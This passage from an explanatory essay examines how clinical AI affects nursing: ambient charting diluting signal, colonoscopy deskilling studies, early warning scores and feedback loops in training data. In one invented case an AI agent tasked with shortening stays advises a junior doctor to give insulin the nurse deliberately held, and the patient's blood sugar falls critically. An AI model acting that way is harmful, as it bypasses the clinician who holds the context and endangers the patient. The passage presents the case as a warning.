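Ambient documentation could also erase a signal that nurses send unintentionally when they chart. During a shift, a nurse enters about one flowsheet value a minute on average. *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that nurses make some entries because a policy requires them and others because they judge that something is worth recording. In her slides, Rossetti calls the required entries noise, since they hardly vary between patients, and the extra ones signal.

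The paper consists of 12 warnings to developers, each beginning "Do not assume", and one permitted assumption, that a nurse who takes the time to record something no rule requires probably has a good reason. CONCERN, the warning system tested in 74 hospital units, depends heavily on this assumption.

Automatic entries would dilute the signal. In the intensive-care data described earlier, patients who later deteriorated had 52% more heart rate readings in 24 hours than other patients (37.5 against 24.7). If monitors also filed a reading every five minutes for every patient, both averages would rise by 288 and the difference would shrink to 4%. A developer could filter out the automatic readings if the data identified them, but Rossetti and colleagues warn that exported data may not show which values came from a monitor or from listening software.

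Optional comments could become less informative in a similar way. When a nurse chooses to type "grey, not himself" in a comment box, the choice to comment itself suggests concern. If software drafts a comment for every patient, the presence of a comment no longer indicates concern, though its wording still might. A language model that read the comments could recover some of the information that counting them would no longer provide.

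The timing of entries might even become more informative. The article in Fierce Healthcare describes a nurse who used to piece together her shift's notes at the end of the day and now charts as she goes. A system like CONCERN reacts late when nurses chart late, so earlier charting could make it react sooner.

It is therefore unclear whether a charting-based model would get better or worse overall. Losing the signal is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a test of such a model before and after wards adopted ambient documentation. Rossetti and colleagues raise the problem without measuring it. A hospital could run a model in the background while its wards adopted the software at different times, then compare the model's AUROC before and after each change.

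### A dose the nurse held back

Missing entries are easy to misread too, and the consequences are more serious when software acts on them. In an invented case from Rossetti's slides, a patient with normal blood sugar is due insulin with a meal, but the meal hasn't arrived. Insulin without food can lower blood sugar dangerously, so the nurse holds the dose. An hour later there is still no meal, and the nurse gives the patient crackers. In the third hour the meal arrives, and the nurse rechecks the blood sugar and gives the insulin. Unless someone charts the missing meal, the record shows only a late dose.

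In another version, the hospital has an AI agent whose task is to shorten patients' stays. In the second hour, the agent detects a departure from the protocol and advises a junior doctor to give the patient the insulin. The doctor does, and the patient's blood sugar falls critically low.

This hypothetical case is a warning, and it requires no unusual mistake. The agent applies the protocol correctly to the data it has, and the doctor follows a recommendation that looks routine. Only the nurse knows why the dose is late, and the agent contacted someone else. Rossetti also points out that nurses face blame either way, since a manager can ask why they didn't follow the protocol or why they didn't use their judgment.

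### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

Nurses and doctors can correct a model only if they can still judge a patient without it. The best-known evidence that AI weakens this ability is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on screen during a colonoscopy. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer.

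The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. All were experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

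Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The study could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. The doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study does not report how long they spent inspecting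 the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could be partly regression to the mean.

An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about 20%. If it did so here, the 25.3% rate with AI in the bottom row of the table would correspond to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% that the doctors achieved. On this reading, the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it had already begun to depend on it. The Polish figures are consistent with both explanations.

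Any loss may also have mattered less than the headline figure suggests. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same in both periods, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring by themselves.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if nobody can cope when the software fails, so they recommend regular practice with the AI off. But the study didn't measure what the doctors did with any attention they saved, and three of its Polish researchers called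 it "hypothesis-generating" in their reply.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had tested for deskilling in a trial published that June, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and found none. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

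| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group clearly got better or worse at working without AI. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 for the experienced doctors (interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the others (0.79 to 1.34). The trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the evidence for that group is weaker.

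The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Polish design is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know what will happen on the day its system fails, because its staff will have been using AI until the day before.

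It is uncertain how far either result applies to a nurse's worry, because finding a polyp means searching a picture, while a worried nurse compares a patient with how he was yesterday. The closest evidence from ordinary consultations comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that five of 17 doctors said they remembered patients less well when software wrote the notes. One had used typing as a check. If the note on a patient with a fever and a runny nose looked too short, the doctor would wonder, "What bucket of questions did I forget to ask?" Without that prompt, the doctor might not notice the gap until the patient had left. A doctor can lose a check like this as soon as the typing stops, before any skill fades.

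### Watching the score

Staff who keep their skills may still stop using them if a score directs their attention elsewhere. Nurses have complained about this since before hospitals used AI. For *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, Danish researchers held focus groups with nurses who used the National Early Warning Score and a newer version. The nurses thought scoring was worthwhile, but some found the older score rigid. One, with 24 years' experience, said the way Denmark introduced it in 2012 swept aside the "clinical gaze", which the score should have supported. Nurses sometimes felt they had to change a score that didn't match what they saw, and the newer version lets them do so openly.

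A study summarized in *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* (Galiano, Moreno Fergusson and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion. It drew on interviews with 17 nursing staff at a hospital in southern England, where managers used electronic data to make nurses follow a protocol more closely. Automation reduced the nurses' workload, but it also removed the informal ways they had balanced the protocol against their own judgment. Some nurses then resisted covertly, which could make patients less safe.

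These accounts show that some nurses feel scores displace their judgment, but they don't show how often staff check a score instead of a patient. Experiments with medical images come closer to measuring attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, and another in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support. These findings may not apply to ward nurses, whose work is very different from reading images.

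It is equally hard to show that staff wait for a threshold before they call. The Dutch surgical nurses who were worried despite normal vital signs called the doctor only about one time in ten. They may have been waiting for the numbers to change, or may have been only slightly worried. Other evidence suggests that staff pay too little attention to scores. *Imperfect Implementation of an Early Warning Scoring System*, a 2013 study of a Danish hospital, found that staff often didn't react to abnormal scores as the rules required. In most cases they had reasoned correctly about the patient, and sometimes acted, but hadn't documented it.

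Good average results could conceal harm to some patients. In a hypothetical example, a hospital introduces a deterioration score, and staff notice 30 deteriorating patients three hours earlier than they otherwise would have. For 20 others, nurses who would once have called at the first sign of trouble wait four hours for the score to rise. The hospital gains 90 hours of warning and loses 80, so the score helps on average, but the 20 patients whose nurses had noticed something the score missed are worse off. The CONCERN trial reported fewer deaths on units that displayed a score, but even it could not rule out a loss of this kind. To detect one, a hospital would have to record when nurses first became worried and check whether they took longer to call after the score was introduced.

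### Who asks the nurses

Nurses' reported opinions of AI depend partly on who asks and what they ask. In the Mercy pilot, about two thirds of nurses surveyed said that the tool had eased their workload and reduced burnout. Mercy chose the tool and is tracking its results. In the German study, run by the software's developer, nurses became more satisfied with the documentation system, but they expected less improvement in documentation quality than they had at the start and were slightly less inclined to call the software a good idea.

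The American Nurses Association convened experts who warned, among other risks, that overreliance on AI could erode clinical judgment and that accountability could be unclear when AI influences a decision. These warnings reflect the experts' consensus rather than survey data. Rossetti quotes nurses from a national study by her group. One welcomed AI but wanted room for the judgment of the person "laying eyes on the patient". Another said that full automation without human involvement "really scares me".

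The reported surveys measured workload and satisfaction, and the complaints about lost judgment come from small groups of volunteers, so neither shows how often software outweighs a nurse's assessment. A more useful survey would cover the last time each nurse disagreed with a score, whether the score or the nurse's assessment prevailed, and what happened to the patient. Ideally, someone other than the employer, the vendor or a union would run it.

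### Alerts that change the data

Even if nurses' habits stay the same, acting on an alert changes the outcomes that later models learn from, just as acting on a worry does. In the invented hospital from earlier, the model predicts a 20% risk of deterioration for 100 patients and 2% for 1,000 patients, and 20 patients in each group deteriorate. The model's AUROC is 0.71.

Suppose the hospital now sends an alert for each of the 100 high-risk patients, and doctors respond in time to prevent 16 of the 20 deteriorations. In the new records, only 4 of the 100 deteriorate, and the same scores have an AUROC of 0.54, little better than guessing. A manager who looked only at this figure might switch the model off, even though its alerts were helping doctors prevent deteriorations.

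Retraining could do the same harm automatically. A new model trained on these records would give the 100 patients a risk of 4%, which is below the hospital's 5% threshold. The alerts would stop, doctors would no longer come, and deterioration would return to 20 in 100. If prompt treatment prevented only half of the 20 cases, the estimated risk would be 10% and the alerts would continue. The effect is therefore strongest where alerts prevent the most deterioration. A developer could try to account for the treatment, but that requires data on similar untreated patients, and a hospital that acts on every alert has few of them.

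Alerts can also make it harder to tell from the records when a clinician was worried. Suppose doctors order 100 lactate tests because they are worried, and 30 of those patients have sepsis. The hospital then makes the test automatic after every alert, which adds 300 tests, and 30 of the added patients have sepsis. Sepsis is now present in 15% of all tested patients, so a model trained on the later records would link a worried doctor's order to a 15% chance of sepsis instead of 30%. The hospital could prevent this by recording whether a person or an alert prompted each test.

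AI-written text can also become input for later models. If a doctor doesn't notice that a draft note has recorded a remark about heartburn as a diagnosis, the next model given the record will treat the diagnosis as fact.

The Polish study may be a real example of a similar problem. Someone who saw only the colonoscopies done after the AI arrived would conclude that it had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the rate before the AI arrived was 28.4%, which suggests a less favourable interpretation, although the change in patients makes that comparison uncertain. Once every centre has used AI for years, there will be no recent pre-AI rate to compare with.

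Hospitals can collect clean data by running a model silently before they switch its alerts on. The Massachusetts researchers who tested Epic's updated sepsis model did this, so its alerts could not have changed the outcomes. But such data go out of date as patients and treatments change. To get new data, a hospital would have to withhold some alerts at random, which doctors may refuse to accept once they believe the alerts save lives. Withholding alerts might be easier to justify for patients whose risk is close to the threshold, because it is least clear that a review would help them.
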